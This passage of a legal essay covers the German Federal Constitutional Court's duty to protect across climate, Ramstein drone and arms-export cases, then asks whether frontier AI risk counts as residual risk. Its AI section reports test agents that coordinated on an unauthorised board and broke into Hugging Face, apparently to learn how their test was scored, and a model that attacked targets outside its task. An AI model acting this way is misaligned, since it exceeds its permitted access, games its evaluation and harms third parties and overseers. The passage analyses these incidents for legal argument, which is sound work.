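The clearest success for the duty to protect since Neubauer has been the triage order of December 2021, which did not concern the climate. Climate campaigners mostly reused the argument about future freedom that had succeeded in Neubauer, and the Federal Constitutional Court soon limited it. In its 2025 Ramstein judgment, the Court extended the duty to people abroad who are threatened by another state, but under conditions that the complainants could not meet.

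### The Länder, a speed limit and the climate programme

On 18 January 2022 a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court refused eleven complaints about climate protection in the Länder (1 BvR 1565/21 and others). Some complainants attacked existing Land laws, while others objected that their Land had not legislated a path for reducing emissions (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways*, 2022). The second group included a minor and two men who complained about Saxony (text of the order, Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022).

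The complaints against the Länder failed because no Land had a CO2 budget of its own. In Neubauer, the federal Act allowed a definite amount of emissions, which the Court could compare with what remained for the whole country. *German constitutional court rejects complaints against federal states climate protection laws*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the lack of specific reduction targets or budgets at Land level as the reason for the refusal. If Saxony kept a coal-fired power station open for five more years, faster cuts in Bavaria might make up for it, so nobody can say how much freedom people in Saxony would lose in the 2030s as a result.

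This has the awkward consequence that a Land with no emissions budget is harder to sue than one with a generous budget, which its residents can at least challenge. The duty to protect ought to help residents of a Land without a budget, because it covers inaction. But people in Saxony could hardly claim that the state had left them without any protection, since the federal Act also protects them and had passed the Court's test less than a year earlier. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Restmenge, keine Vorwirkung* (2022) points out that the chamber still did not release the Länder from responsibility for the climate.

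Later in 2022 the Court refused a complaint that demanded a general speed limit on German motorways. The complainants had not explained in enough detail why the lack of a speed limit in particular would force the state to restrict their freedom later. Almost anyone who demands a single measure will face this problem, because the state can usually cut emissions by the same amount in other ways.

A third group challenged the government's climate programme of October 2023. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das am 04.10.2023 von der Bundesregierung* (2025), a chamber told them to go to the administrative courts first. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (Federal Administrative Court) then held in *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026) that the targets in the Climate Change Act are binding and that an environmental association can sue to have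 the programme supplemented. As with nuclear reactors, people could demand more under a statute than under Article 2(2). However, parliament can change a statute, and it had already done so.

### The complaints against the 2024 amendment

Under the original Climate Change Act, a ministry whose sector exceeded its annual emission limit had to propose an emergency programme. Under the amendment of 15 July 2024, the government has to act only if projections show, two years in a row, that Germany's emissions from all sectors combined will exceed the total allowed until 2030.

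Suppose transport emits 10 million tonnes too much in one year, while a recession cuts industrial emissions by 12 million tonnes. Under the new rule nobody has to respond, although the transport ministry would have had to under the old one. One argument for the change is that a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a lorry or a steelworks, so the government can look for the cheapest cuts. But industrial emissions can rise again when the recession ends, and the cars people bought in the meantime will still be on the road.

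Several groups complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the Bundestag's list of pending cases, Deutsche Umwelthilfe and several individuals invoked the right to life and physical integrity as well as the protection of freedom over time (1 BvR 1699/24). In a second complaint (1 BvR 2098/24), published by the solar energy association SFV, the complainants ask the Court to declare the new provisions void, or at least incompatible with the Basic Law, and to set parliament a deadline for better ones. In a circular published by Greenpeace, the lawyers in a third case (1 BvR 2113/24) argue that the state must set an ambitious enough path to climate neutrality, monitor and correct it reliably, and take effective measures in time. They want the Court to apply the strict proportionality test that goes with the argument about freedom.

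In KlimaSeniorinnen (2024), a case brought by older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights required states to set binding targets and a timetable for climate neutrality, quantify the emissions they still allow themselves, and act in time to stay within that amount. German courts have to consider such rulings when they interpret the Basic Law, so Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) lists the judgment among the developments since 2021 that its complaint describes, along with newer and smaller estimates of the CO2 budget.

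The Court seems to be taking these complaints more seriously than those of 2022. On 30 July 2025 it invited comments from the Rat für Nachhaltige Entwicklung (2025), the government's advisory council on sustainability. It also asked for an expert statement from the Expertenrat für Klimafragen, which checks the government's climate policy. The Expertenrat's *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025) covers four complaints.

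In March 2026 the Hamburg law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), which represents the complainants in the third case, replied to the government's defence. The firm, describing its opponent's argument, claims that the government mostly denied having a constitutional responsibility and did not dispute the facts. It also claims that the government had weakened or reversed measures since the complaint began. The lawyers in the second case, Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), followed in May with further evidence that the correction mechanism had become much weaker. In July, Rechtsanwälte Günther cited a new heating law as an example of the effects. The Court had apparently not ruled by the end of November 2026.

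By then, according to dpa-AFX's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, the environmental association BUND and others, including students and school pupils, had filed a new complaint against three laws. The first again allows people to install new oil and gas heating, the second subsidises new gas-fired power stations, and the third permits companies to store captured CO2 underground. BUND argues that all three prolong fossil fuel use beyond 2045, when Germany is supposed to be climate neutral. The economics ministry replied that it stands by the targets and that all its laws serve them. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Nicht mit dem Klimaschutz vereinbar* (2026), Deutsche Umwelthilfe had already filed a complaint against the heating law, which requires new oil and gas heating to use a growing share of CO2-neutral fuel from 2029.

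Lawyers who advise on such laws do not treat the duty to protect as having become stricter. In an opinion on the heating bill, the law firm Rosin Büdenbender found no breach of Article 2(2), because parliament was acting, its measures were not obviously unsuitable, and dropping one instrument did not lower the overall level of protection far enough to breach the duty. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), discusses five limits on parliament's freedom in climate law under separate headings, none of which is the duty to protect life: freedom over time, the special duty of care, the duty to revise, openness about a fundamental change of course, and a ban on making things worse.

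### Drone strikes through Ramstein

The United States has used an air base at Ramstein, in Rhineland-Palatinate, since the early 1950s. In *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, Frau and Brunner (2026) report that the US air force told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it would build a satellite relay station there, partly to steer armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection.

In August 2012 an American drone killed relatives of the later complainants in their home village in Yemen. In 2014 the complainants sued Germany, because German courts cannot give orders to the United States. They wanted the government to stop the use of Ramstein for such missions. Three courts gave three different answers:

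- In 2015 the administrative court in Cologne dismissed the case. As GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) explains, it asked only whether the government's view that the strikes were lawful was reasonable.
- In 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster ordered the government to satisfy itself, through suitable measures, that the Americans used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law.
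- In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court reversed this. It considered that Germany had in any case done enough by obtaining an American assurance.

The complainants then turned to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose Second Senate ruled against them on 15 July 2025 (2 BvR 508/21).

### From a general mandate to a concrete duty

The Court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect (*Schutzauftrag*) fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, even where a case has foreign elements. Frau and Brunner trace this mandate to Article 2(2), the commitment to human rights in Article 1(2), and the constitution's openness to international law. The mandate is purely objective, so it gives individuals no claim. If it did, anyone harmed by any government in the world could try to sue Germany.

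The mandate can, however, become a concrete duty to protect that a particular person can enforce. The Court had reasoned similarly in 2021, in a case about software flaws that the police might exploit for surveillance. There, the state's general mandate became a concrete duty to protect users from attackers once an authority learned of a security gap.

The Ramstein judgment sets two conditions for a concrete duty when another state endangers people abroad.

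The danger must have a sufficient connection to German state power. The Court judges this from all the circumstances and requires a specific German contribution of some weight.

There must also be a serious danger that the other state will *systematically* violate rules of international law that protect life. Weighty indications must give reason to seriously fear such violations, and the mere possibility of them is not enough.

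The duty to protect does not depend on the complainant's nationality or place of residence. The Court went further on both points than in Neubauer, where it left open whether Germany owes people in Bangladesh any such duty.

The second condition is hard to meet. In Kalkar, a small probability of a terrible accident was enough to trigger the duty, and the CERN chamber would have considered any intelligible account that experts could not dismiss. A Yemeni family might prove that one strike unlawfully killed two of its members and still lose, because one unlawful strike is not a systematic violation. Some restriction of this kind is understandable, since Germany cannot supervise every operation of an ally, while its government can notice and raise a pattern of violations. But the people most likely to sue are those who know about a single attack.

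### Why the complaint failed

The complaint failed on the second condition. DW's *US drone war* (2025) reports that the Court found no systematic violation and stressed the government's leeway in foreign policy. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a relay station is a weighty enough contribution. *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*, from the regional news site osna.fm, also reports that the question of German responsibility remained open.

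The main legal dispute was about whom American forces may target. The United States regarded members of groups such as al-Qaida in Yemen as fighters in an armed conflict, and the complainants thought the American criteria were too broad. The Court did not settle this itself. Under one of the official headnotes, judges must give decisive weight to the legal view of the German organs responsible for foreign and security policy if that view is defensible.

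This deference attracted most of the criticism. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) welcomes the recognition of a duty where the danger comes from another state, but argues that the Court missed the chance to strengthen it by letting judges fully review the government's reading of international law. *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), by the ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported the complainants, says that the Court failed to send a strong signal although nobody disputes that Ramstein is central to the drone missions. JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025) reports that the complainants called the ruling "dangerous and disturbing".

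The first of these objections is the strongest. In the nuclear cases, judges deferred to the executive about cracks in steel because the licensing authority had engineers and they did not. But judges are trained to answer questions of law, such as whether a man who drives a car for an armed group is a lawful target. The government also has an interest in the answer, because it would be very inconvenient for it if a court found that its most important ally breaks the law. The Court's defenders can reply that there is often no court that could settle such a question of international law for everyone, and that Germany would be in a difficult position if its judges and its foreign minister told Washington different things. These points support some restraint, but they do not explain why it should apply to the question that decides whether a duty exists at all. A court could find that the duty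 exists and still leave the government free to choose between raising the matter privately and closing the relay station.

### Tank parts for Israel

Verfassungsblog's *Vertrauen und Vertretbarkeit* (2025) predicted within a week of the Ramstein judgment that it would matter for German arms deliveries to Israel. That prediction was tested on 3 February 2026 in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Genehmigungen für die Ausfuhr von Rüstungsgütern nach Israel* (2026). The complainant, a Palestinian living in Gaza, had lost his wife and daughter in one Israeli air strike and his father and three brothers in another. He challenged two export permits from October 2024 for tank gearbox housings worth about 4.5 million euros in total.

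The administrative court in Frankfurt had found no sufficient connection between the permits and the danger to him. It reasoned that Israel might use the tanks in Gaza but might also use them to defend itself elsewhere, and that not every use breaks the law. Hesse's higher administrative court added that any harm would depend on later decisions by other people at an unknown time. It also held that export law already takes human rights into account and that the constitution does not always require that individuals be able to enforce this protection.

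A chamber of the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint as inadmissible because the complainant had not sufficiently shown that the courts violated his right to effective legal protection when they denied that the state had a concrete duty to protect. It also held that the Basic Law does not generally require export law to give third parties a right to sue. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* criticises the order using the criteria the Court had developed less than a year earlier.

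The Frankfurt court's argument could defeat most claims about goods, because several parties handle almost any export before it harms anyone. But Germany itself granted these permits, which looks like a more direct contribution than tolerating a relay station on an ally's base. After two cases, it is still unclear what German contribution would be sufficient.

### People in Germany and dangers from abroad

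The Ramstein conditions apply to a duty towards people outside Germany, such as someone in Yemen, who must show why Germany in particular should protect them. Someone who lives in Germany does not have to show this, because the German state governs the place where the harm would occur.

| Who is at risk | Who creates the danger | When Germany has a concrete duty |
|---|---|---|
| People in Germany | Someone in Germany | Under the ordinary rules |
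| People in Germany | A foreign state or company | Probably under the ordinary rules, but Germany has fewer means |
| People abroad | A foreign state, with a German contribution | Under the two Ramstein conditions |
| People abroad | A foreign company, with a German contribution | Open |

The second row rests on earlier cases. An American decision had endangered the residents near the nerve gas depots, but the Court still expected German authorities to see to their safety. In Neubauer, most of the emissions came from abroad. The Court did not require the complainants in either case to show a systematic violation of international law, and such a requirement would make little sense. If a chemical works in a neighbouring country poisons a river that supplies German towns, the people who drink the water are in danger whether or not the owner broke a treaty.

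A resident who invokes the duty to protect must still be personally at risk. A man from Kaiserslautern, the town next to Ramstein, asked the government to monitor the drone missions or, if the Americans refused, to forbid the use of the base for them. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht ruled against him too. Living beside the base did little to support his claim, because the drones were aimed at people in Yemen.

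Germany's duty depends on what it can do. It cannot inspect the chemical works, but it can press the neighbouring government to do so, and it can warn the waterworks and prepare other sources of drinking water. The residents would have a good case if Germany did none of this, but a much harder one if it sent one diplomatic note and built one emergency well. The Court would probably be even more cautious than usual because the case involves foreign policy. It might also accept the government's account of how safe the works is, as it largely did with the American depots.

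If the foreign company sells its product in Germany, however, the state can act against it by nearly the same means as against a domestic company. For example, it can keep a faulty gas boiler out of German flats just as easily when the maker is abroad, although European Union law limits what Germany may do alone. The state therefore has much less reason to argue that the danger is beyond its control.

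## Is the risk from frontier AI a residual risk that citizens must bear

Foreign companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because they sell access to it in Germany, the state can restrict it much as it can restrict a foreign-made gas boiler sold there. A resident who fears that such a model will help kill large numbers of people could therefore ask whether the state owes more protection or whether the danger is part of the residual risk everyone must accept.

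None of the decisions that shaped the duty to protect concerned AI. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on data analysis software used by the police in Hesse. But Klaus (2025), in *Digitales Risiko*, a dissertation on European digital law, presents that judgment as a case about state interference, which concerns the defensive right rather than the duty to protect. Anyone who applies the duty to protect to frontier AI has to reason from cases about other dangers, and a court could reach a different conclusion.

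Legal scholars have also had to keep up with the technology. In 2020 Eifert, a scholar of public law, wrote about "weak" AI, meaning systems limited to particular tasks, which he expected to lead to care robots and self-driving cars. He thought society had put off addressing the opportunities and risks of AI for decades. Klaus remarks that when the European Commission proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, hardly anyone seems to have foreseen the mass use of chatbots a few years later. He thinks a regulation that ignored general-purpose models would have been out of date on the day it took effect in 2024. The duty to revise the law exists for changes of this kind, though the Court in Kalkar had changes over decades in mind.

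### A duty to protect computers

The closest precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021), which dealt with security flaws in software. A police law in Baden-Württemberg allows officers to read a suspect's messages by secretly breaking into a phone or computer. They can do this through a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw the developer does not know about and so cannot fix. The complainants argued that the law gave the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which left everyone else exposed to criminals who found the same flaws.

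The Court held that the state must help to protect IT systems from attacks by third parties. It based this mandate on the privacy of telecommunications and on a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, rather than on the right to life, reasoning that people can now hardly exercise their freedoms without using such systems. The general mandate becomes a specific duty when the possible damage is large, the people affected cannot protect themselves, and an authority knows of a flaw that the developer does not know about.

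Even then, the complainants could not demand that the police report every flaw immediately. The legislature must make rules under which the authority weighs the risks and benefits each time, and the authority must tell the developer about the flaw unless the interest in keeping it open is greater.

Suppose a German authority tests a new AI model and the model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. If the software's developer does not know about the flaw, the Court's 2021 order applies almost directly. If the test shows only that the model is very good at finding flaws, the authority knows of a dangerous tool but not of a particular flaw. The complainants in 2021 had not claimed that authorities must search for flaws, and the Court did not require it. A duty based on knowledge of a dangerous capability would therefore be new, but it would be a fairly short step, since the state would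 again know something that hospitals and patients do not.

The complaint still failed, for reasons that would also be obstacles for anyone who sued over AI. Someone who claims that parliament has protected people too little must discuss the whole body of relevant law and explain why it falls short. These complainants had not dealt adequately with the rules on data protection assessments, a reporting standard for security incidents, or a cybersecurity act that took effect only after they had filed their complaint. The Court also thought they should have gone to the administrative courts first, because the law in this area was new and its meaning was unsettled.

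Complainants challenging the state's handling of frontier AI would have to address European AI law, cybersecurity law, criminal law and the rules on handling pathogens, and keep their complaint current as these changed. The Court was more lenient in Neubauer because parliament had passed a broad climate framework that the complainants could attack as a whole.

### Is the fear better supported than the one about CERN?

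A complainant needs facts as well as legal arguments. The chamber in the CERN case asked for an intelligible account of how the feared harm could occur, one that experts could not simply dismiss. For AI there are at least three such accounts, involving biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, and the evidence for them differs a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats them as separate risks.

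In a misuse scenario, someone who wants to kill many people uses a model to get past the steps in making a biological weapon that would otherwise defeat them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, then killed people there with sarin two years later. The only new element is how much skill a model adds. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

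**Cyberattack.** On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. None of its models had reached that level before. In the 2025 version of the framework, one way to reach it was to find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2021 order concerned the same kind of flaw, but here a machine would find the flaws and might find a great many.

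**Loss of control** means that an AI system pursues something nobody wanted and the people responsible cannot stop it. The best-documented warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to work out how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found only a week later that its own agents were probably responsible.

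A result from Britain's AI Security Institute followed two months later, reported in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 6.3 per cent.

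A complainant about AI could cite the manufacturers' own statements, while the woman who sued over the collider had no such evidence. Courts usually give weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. These statements are less clear-cut than a chemical firm's admission that its tank leaks, because a reputation for dangerously powerful models may also attract customers and investors. But METR had no product to sell, and the Critical rating led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's full cyber abilities, which costs it business.

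The evidence is much weaker for the final steps of a loss of control. The agents in July were taking part in a test that rewarded breaking into systems, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. They did not make copies of themselves that could not be recovered, seize anything that people need to live, or physically harm anyone. A sceptic can fairly say that an overzealous hacking test is far from a catastrophe, and that people would notice and respond before one happened. The complainant would have to answer these points at an adequate technical level. This should be possible, since the week's delay in July bears directly on whether people would notice in time, but judges could reasonably think the delay proves little.

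So the fear of cyberattack has been substantiated, and the fear of biological misuse probably has too. Loss of control clearly meets the lower of the chamber's two requirements, a conceivable connection between the activity and the disaster. It may also meet the higher one, depending on how much agreement among experts a court would require.

### Can anyone show that the harm is practically excluded?

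If a court applied the CERN chamber's standard for apocalyptic harm to frontier AI, someone would have to supply reassuring evidence. At CERN, much of that evidence came from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature, but there is no comparable natural evidence for AI.

Developers rely instead on several layers of protection, similar to the safety systems of a reactor. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block what the training misses, limit who may use the strongest abilities and watch for misuse. These layers plainly reduce the risk, but saying that they practically exclude a catastrophe is a much stronger claim.

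In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra would reach the Critical level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This statement concerned what the model can do, while Kalkar asks about damage to people, so it does not contradict Kalkar's formula as directly as it seems to. Filters, limited access, defenders who use the same tools to repair flaws, and the small number of people who want to commit mass murder can all keep the ability from leading to harm. A court would need to know how well these work together.

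Two surveys give probabilities that could be used to answer this question, though both are older than the models of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) put similar questions to subject experts and to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table compares the median answers with two of the core-melt estimates for the Biblis reactor. The last column assumes the same chance every year.

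| Event | Estimate | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt in one reactor, 1979 | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Core melt in one reactor, 1989, with emergency measures | 4 in 1,000,000 per year | 1 in 250,000 |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, AI researchers | 5 per cent within 100 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI causes extinction, subject experts | 3 per cent by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
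| AI causes extinction, superforecasters | 0.38 per cent by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |

Taken at face value, these estimates would make the risk from frontier AI too high to count as a residual risk. The AI researchers put the yearly chance of existential catastrophe at five times the 1979 estimate for a core melt. Even the superforecasters' total of 0.38 per cent is about 25,000 times the limit that Ord and colleagues calculated for the collider. No reactor with such a chance of killing the whole population would have received a licence.

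But the rows measure different kinds of things. Suppose engineers expect a certain pipe to break once in 1,000 years, and know that each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a break without cooling is one in ten million per year. That estimate may be badly wrong, but another engineer can test the pumps, find that both draw power from the same cable, and correct it.

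A researcher's answer of "5 per cent" on a questionnaire cannot be checked by testing components, as engineers can test the pumps of a reactor. Nor are there past cases from which to calculate how often developing AI ends in catastrophe. Respondents may also have different events in mind, such as an engineered plague or a gradual loss of human power to machines over a century. The answers also depend on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about catastrophe caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was higher, at 10 per cent. That is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability cannot be higher than that of all of them together. The respondents were different people, so they did not contradict themselves individually, but the two medians are inconsistent with each other.

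A court should therefore not compare 5 per cent with one in 10,000 and declare that the threshold has been passed. The surveys are still relevant to Kalkar's test, which refers to the state of science. It is hard to say that science practically excludes a harm when the typical researcher in the field gives it a 5 per cent chance. That figure may be far too high, but researchers would be unlikely to give it for a harm that their own discipline had ruled out. The physicists at CERN, by contrast, agreed in finding no risk.

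Building AI models does not make someone an expert on the fall of civilisations, as a defender of the industry can point out, and this is a good reason to distrust high estimates of the risk. But anyone who has to show that the harm is excluded needs positive evidence, and discrediting the pessimists does not provide any.

The law determines who bears the burden of proof. For a reactor, it was the operator, who had to apply for a licence. In Klaus's assessment, European digital law as a whole has turned away from advance licensing by an authority and regulates how companies are organised instead of setting substantive standards. Without licensing, there is no applicant to bear the burden. In a constitutional complaint, the complainant bears it, and the same gap in knowledge then favours the status quo.

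A court might also decline to apply the standard of practical exclusion at all, as the Senate did in Neubauer, where no government could have ended all emissions at once. This reason for leniency is weaker for AI, because a government can keep a particular model off its market. It still has some force, since attackers elsewhere could use the same model against people in Germany.

### What attackers and irreversible harm change

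Misuse and cyberattacks differ from the collider case because somebody intends the harm. In the Brunsbüttel case, the Federal Administrative Court refused to treat a terrorist attack as a residual risk merely because attacks are rare. The same reasoning fits biological weapons. Nobody has yet killed thousands of people with the help of an AI model, but that is weak evidence about next year, when the models will be better and the people who failed before can try again. However, the Brunsbüttel decision rested on the Atomic Energy Act, and a resident who invokes only Article 2(2) has no right to such strong precautions.

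Loss of control resembles a technical fault in that nobody wants it, but an AI system can keep looking for ways past a barrier. Several independent barriers work well against random faults because they rarely all fail together, but they work much less well against a system that keeps trying. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out of its test environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent, and if the agents can exchange messages, one success may be enough for all of them. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but the other conditions existed in July. For these systems, an authority would do better to ask the question from Brunsbüttel, whether the barrier withstands a capable opponent, than how often it has failed so far.

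The genetic engineering cases add a distinction between what people can take back, such as a bacterium in a steel tank, and what they cannot, such as pollen in the wind. The same distinction applies to AI models. A company can switch off or repair a model that runs only on its own servers. If anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, thousands of people may end up with copies. Nobody can then recall the model, and the company cannot restore any safeguards that those people remove.

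Under the reasoning of the 2010 judgment on genetically modified crops, parliament could set strict conditions for publishing the weights of the most capable models, where European law allows. A developer who argued that the state must first prove the danger would probably lose. The judgment does little to help a resident who wants to force parliament to act.

Neubauer comes closer to obliging the state to act. If its special duty of care applied to AI, the statements by OpenAI and Anthropic would surely count as reliable indications of serious harm, and parliament could not ignore them merely because scientists disagree. But Article 20a limits the duty to protecting animals and the natural foundations of life. An engineered disease that also killed livestock might fall under it, but an attack on the electricity grid would not.

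Some other countries' constitutions share this limitation. Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, report that 70 constitutions in force mention future generations or posterity, most in connection with the environment or natural resources. They expect people who want to build on Neubauer to face obstacles, but think that sufficiently creative and compelling cases could develop the law further.

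Such a case would probably have to start from Article 2(2). The first headnote of the BVerfG's *Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 24. März 2021* (2021), the German text of Neubauer, also bases the duty towards future generations on that article. The headnote refers to environmental pollution, but it would be very odd if the state had to protect unborn people from a flood but not from a man-made plague. If the right to life covers both, the argument does not need Article 20a. The Court has not, however, found in that right a duty to act on warnings before there is proof, and doing so would be a further step.

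Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022) proposes a more radical rule for courts facing existential risks, among which it names unaligned AI. Where the law permits several acceptable answers, judges should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. The rule would help a complainant whenever existing doctrine leaves a case open, as it often does here. But it assumes that judges can tell which answer favours the future. A company could cite the rule to argue that faster AI development would bring earlier cures for disease, while its opponent could cite it to argue that a slower pace would keep people alive to benefit from them. The rule might work better for narrow questions, such as whether an authority has to investigate a warning, than for deciding how fast a technology should advance.

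### The case for leaving it to parliament

The strongest argument against the complainant is that even if frontier AI is dangerous, judges should not decide what to do about it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages quote the Court's formula, under which the legislature decides "whether, with what level of protection and in what way" to counter situations that it thinks could cause damage.

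Frontier AI seems to fit this rule well. In the two surveys, the estimates for human extinction alone differ by a factor of eight between two groups of careful forecasters. Individual researchers differ far more, and some regard the idea as a distraction. If a court chose among these views, it would be making science policy with less expertise than a parliamentary committee, and it could not easily revise its decision when the next model appeared. In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court observed that leaving everything to statutes can harm fundamental rights in fields where knowledge is constantly changing, and a constitutional ruling is even harder to adapt than a statute.

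In the climate case the Court could rely on the physics of net zero, but it still found no breach of the duty to protect. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, a study of the order, argues that the Court's new construction based on future freedom also failed to solve the underlying problem of how to divide the remaining carbon budget among states. There is no such budget for AI, and a judge who wanted to set a minimum could not say how many tests are enough, or how capable a model may become before parliament has to stop it.

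Developers can invoke freedom of occupation and of research against a ban. Article 2(2) also protects the lives of patients whose hospitals use a model to read scans, and they would have their own complaint if a ban deprived them of an early diagnosis. Woll (2026), in *Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI-Systemen und der Balanceakt regulatorischer Maßnahmen*, stresses that the same systems can promote and endanger human rights at the same time.

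Woll opens with a harm that has already happened. In 2015 the Dutch government introduced SyRI, a system that combined data on income, housing, debts and benefits to look for welfare fraud. The government used it only in areas with above-average poverty, crime and numbers of people on benefits, and outsiders could not see how it reached its results. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using it immediately. Compared with a case like this, a forecast about machines escaping control in 2040 looks speculative, and officials who spend time on the forecast have less time for people whom a computer has wrongly suspected. But SyRI was a government system, so people in Germany could challenge one like it with a defensive right and would not need the duty to protect.

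Most of this seems right, and it would probably defeat a demand for one particular measure, such as a limit on the computing power used for training. It is weaker against more modest demands. Parliament may choose among the answers because the science is unsettled, but it still has to look at the evidence. If serious people put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to one in ten, a government that acts as though it were nothing has also taken a position on the forecasts. And some precautions interfere with hardly anyone's rights. An authority can read the developers' test results, follow incidents such as the one in July and prepare hospitals for an unusual outbreak without knowing which forecast for 2040 is right.

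Judge Mahrenholz asked for little more than this in the nerve gas case of 1987. He was alone in dissenting, which suggests that the present doctrine requires less.

### Misuse, cyberattack and loss of control as residual risks

In Kalkar the Court justified residual risk by the limits of human knowledge. That reason has to fit a danger before the label does.

The concept of residual risk does not fit cyberattacks. It is foreseeable that criminals will use capable models to find flaws, and much of the damage can be avoided by repairing the flaws first, limiting access or separating a hospital's vital machines from the internet. Practical exclusion is also the wrong standard, because it cannot be achieved. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2021 that Germany's federal office for IT security advises users to assume that any software they run contains vulnerabilities. The state therefore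 has a duty to help protect people, as the 2021 order recognised, but it cannot be required to prevent every successful attack. Where an attack could kill, for instance by shutting down intensive care or the water supply, Article 2(2) applies as well, and the state would have to do more than it does to protect people from the theft of their photographs.

Biological misuse is closer to the nerve gas cases than to the collider, because nobody disputes that the pathogens kill. The dispute is about how likely an attack is and how much a model contributes to it. Since an outbreak could kill very many people, even a low probability should be enough to trigger the duty. An attack by a method nobody had thought of might still be a residual risk, but not one of the kind that developers already test for and describe in published documents. The state could also reduce the danger without regulating AI,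 for example by requiring laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who is buying what. This weakens a complainant's demand for a particular rule about models, because parliament can point to other ways of protecting the same people.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three to classify. Klaus discusses the classic three-level model of danger, precaution and residual risk, as well as a two-level model and a concept of risk built around uncertainty. Loss of control shows why lawyers might want an alternative to the classic model. It is probably not yet a danger under police law, since nobody can describe a sufficiently likely course of events from today's models to mass deaths. If the potential harm were ordinary, loss of control would therefore fall under precaution, where parliament may act but a resident can demand little. The CERN chamber's remarks on catastrophic harm, however,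 would already require suitable precautions, although the outcome of that case did not depend on them.

Calling loss of control a residual risk in Kalkar's sense seems hard to defend. Some of the uncertainty is beyond anyone's current knowledge, but much of it exists because developers release new models before they understand the old ones. Longer tests, better containment and a slower pace would reduce it. Someone may decide that the benefits of speed are worth the risk. Marburger thought that industrial societies make such decisions constantly and should admit to them. If parliament has made such a decision, citizens may have to live with it, but nobody should tell them that the risk is unavoidable.

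## Would existing AI law meet the minimum of protection

If the risk from frontier AI is not residual, the state must act against it, and a complainant has to show that the state has done too little. Most of the existing protection comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, so the Bundestag did not have to pass it into German law. Woll describes the Act as product law, which rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. It most resembles the rules for medical devices and lifts, and it works very differently from the Atomic Energy Act.

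### What developers must do

The Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the companies that offer the most capable models. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that arise from these models' high-impact capabilities and could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Commission, the EU's executive, counts biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act therefore covers all three dangers a German complainant would probably raise.

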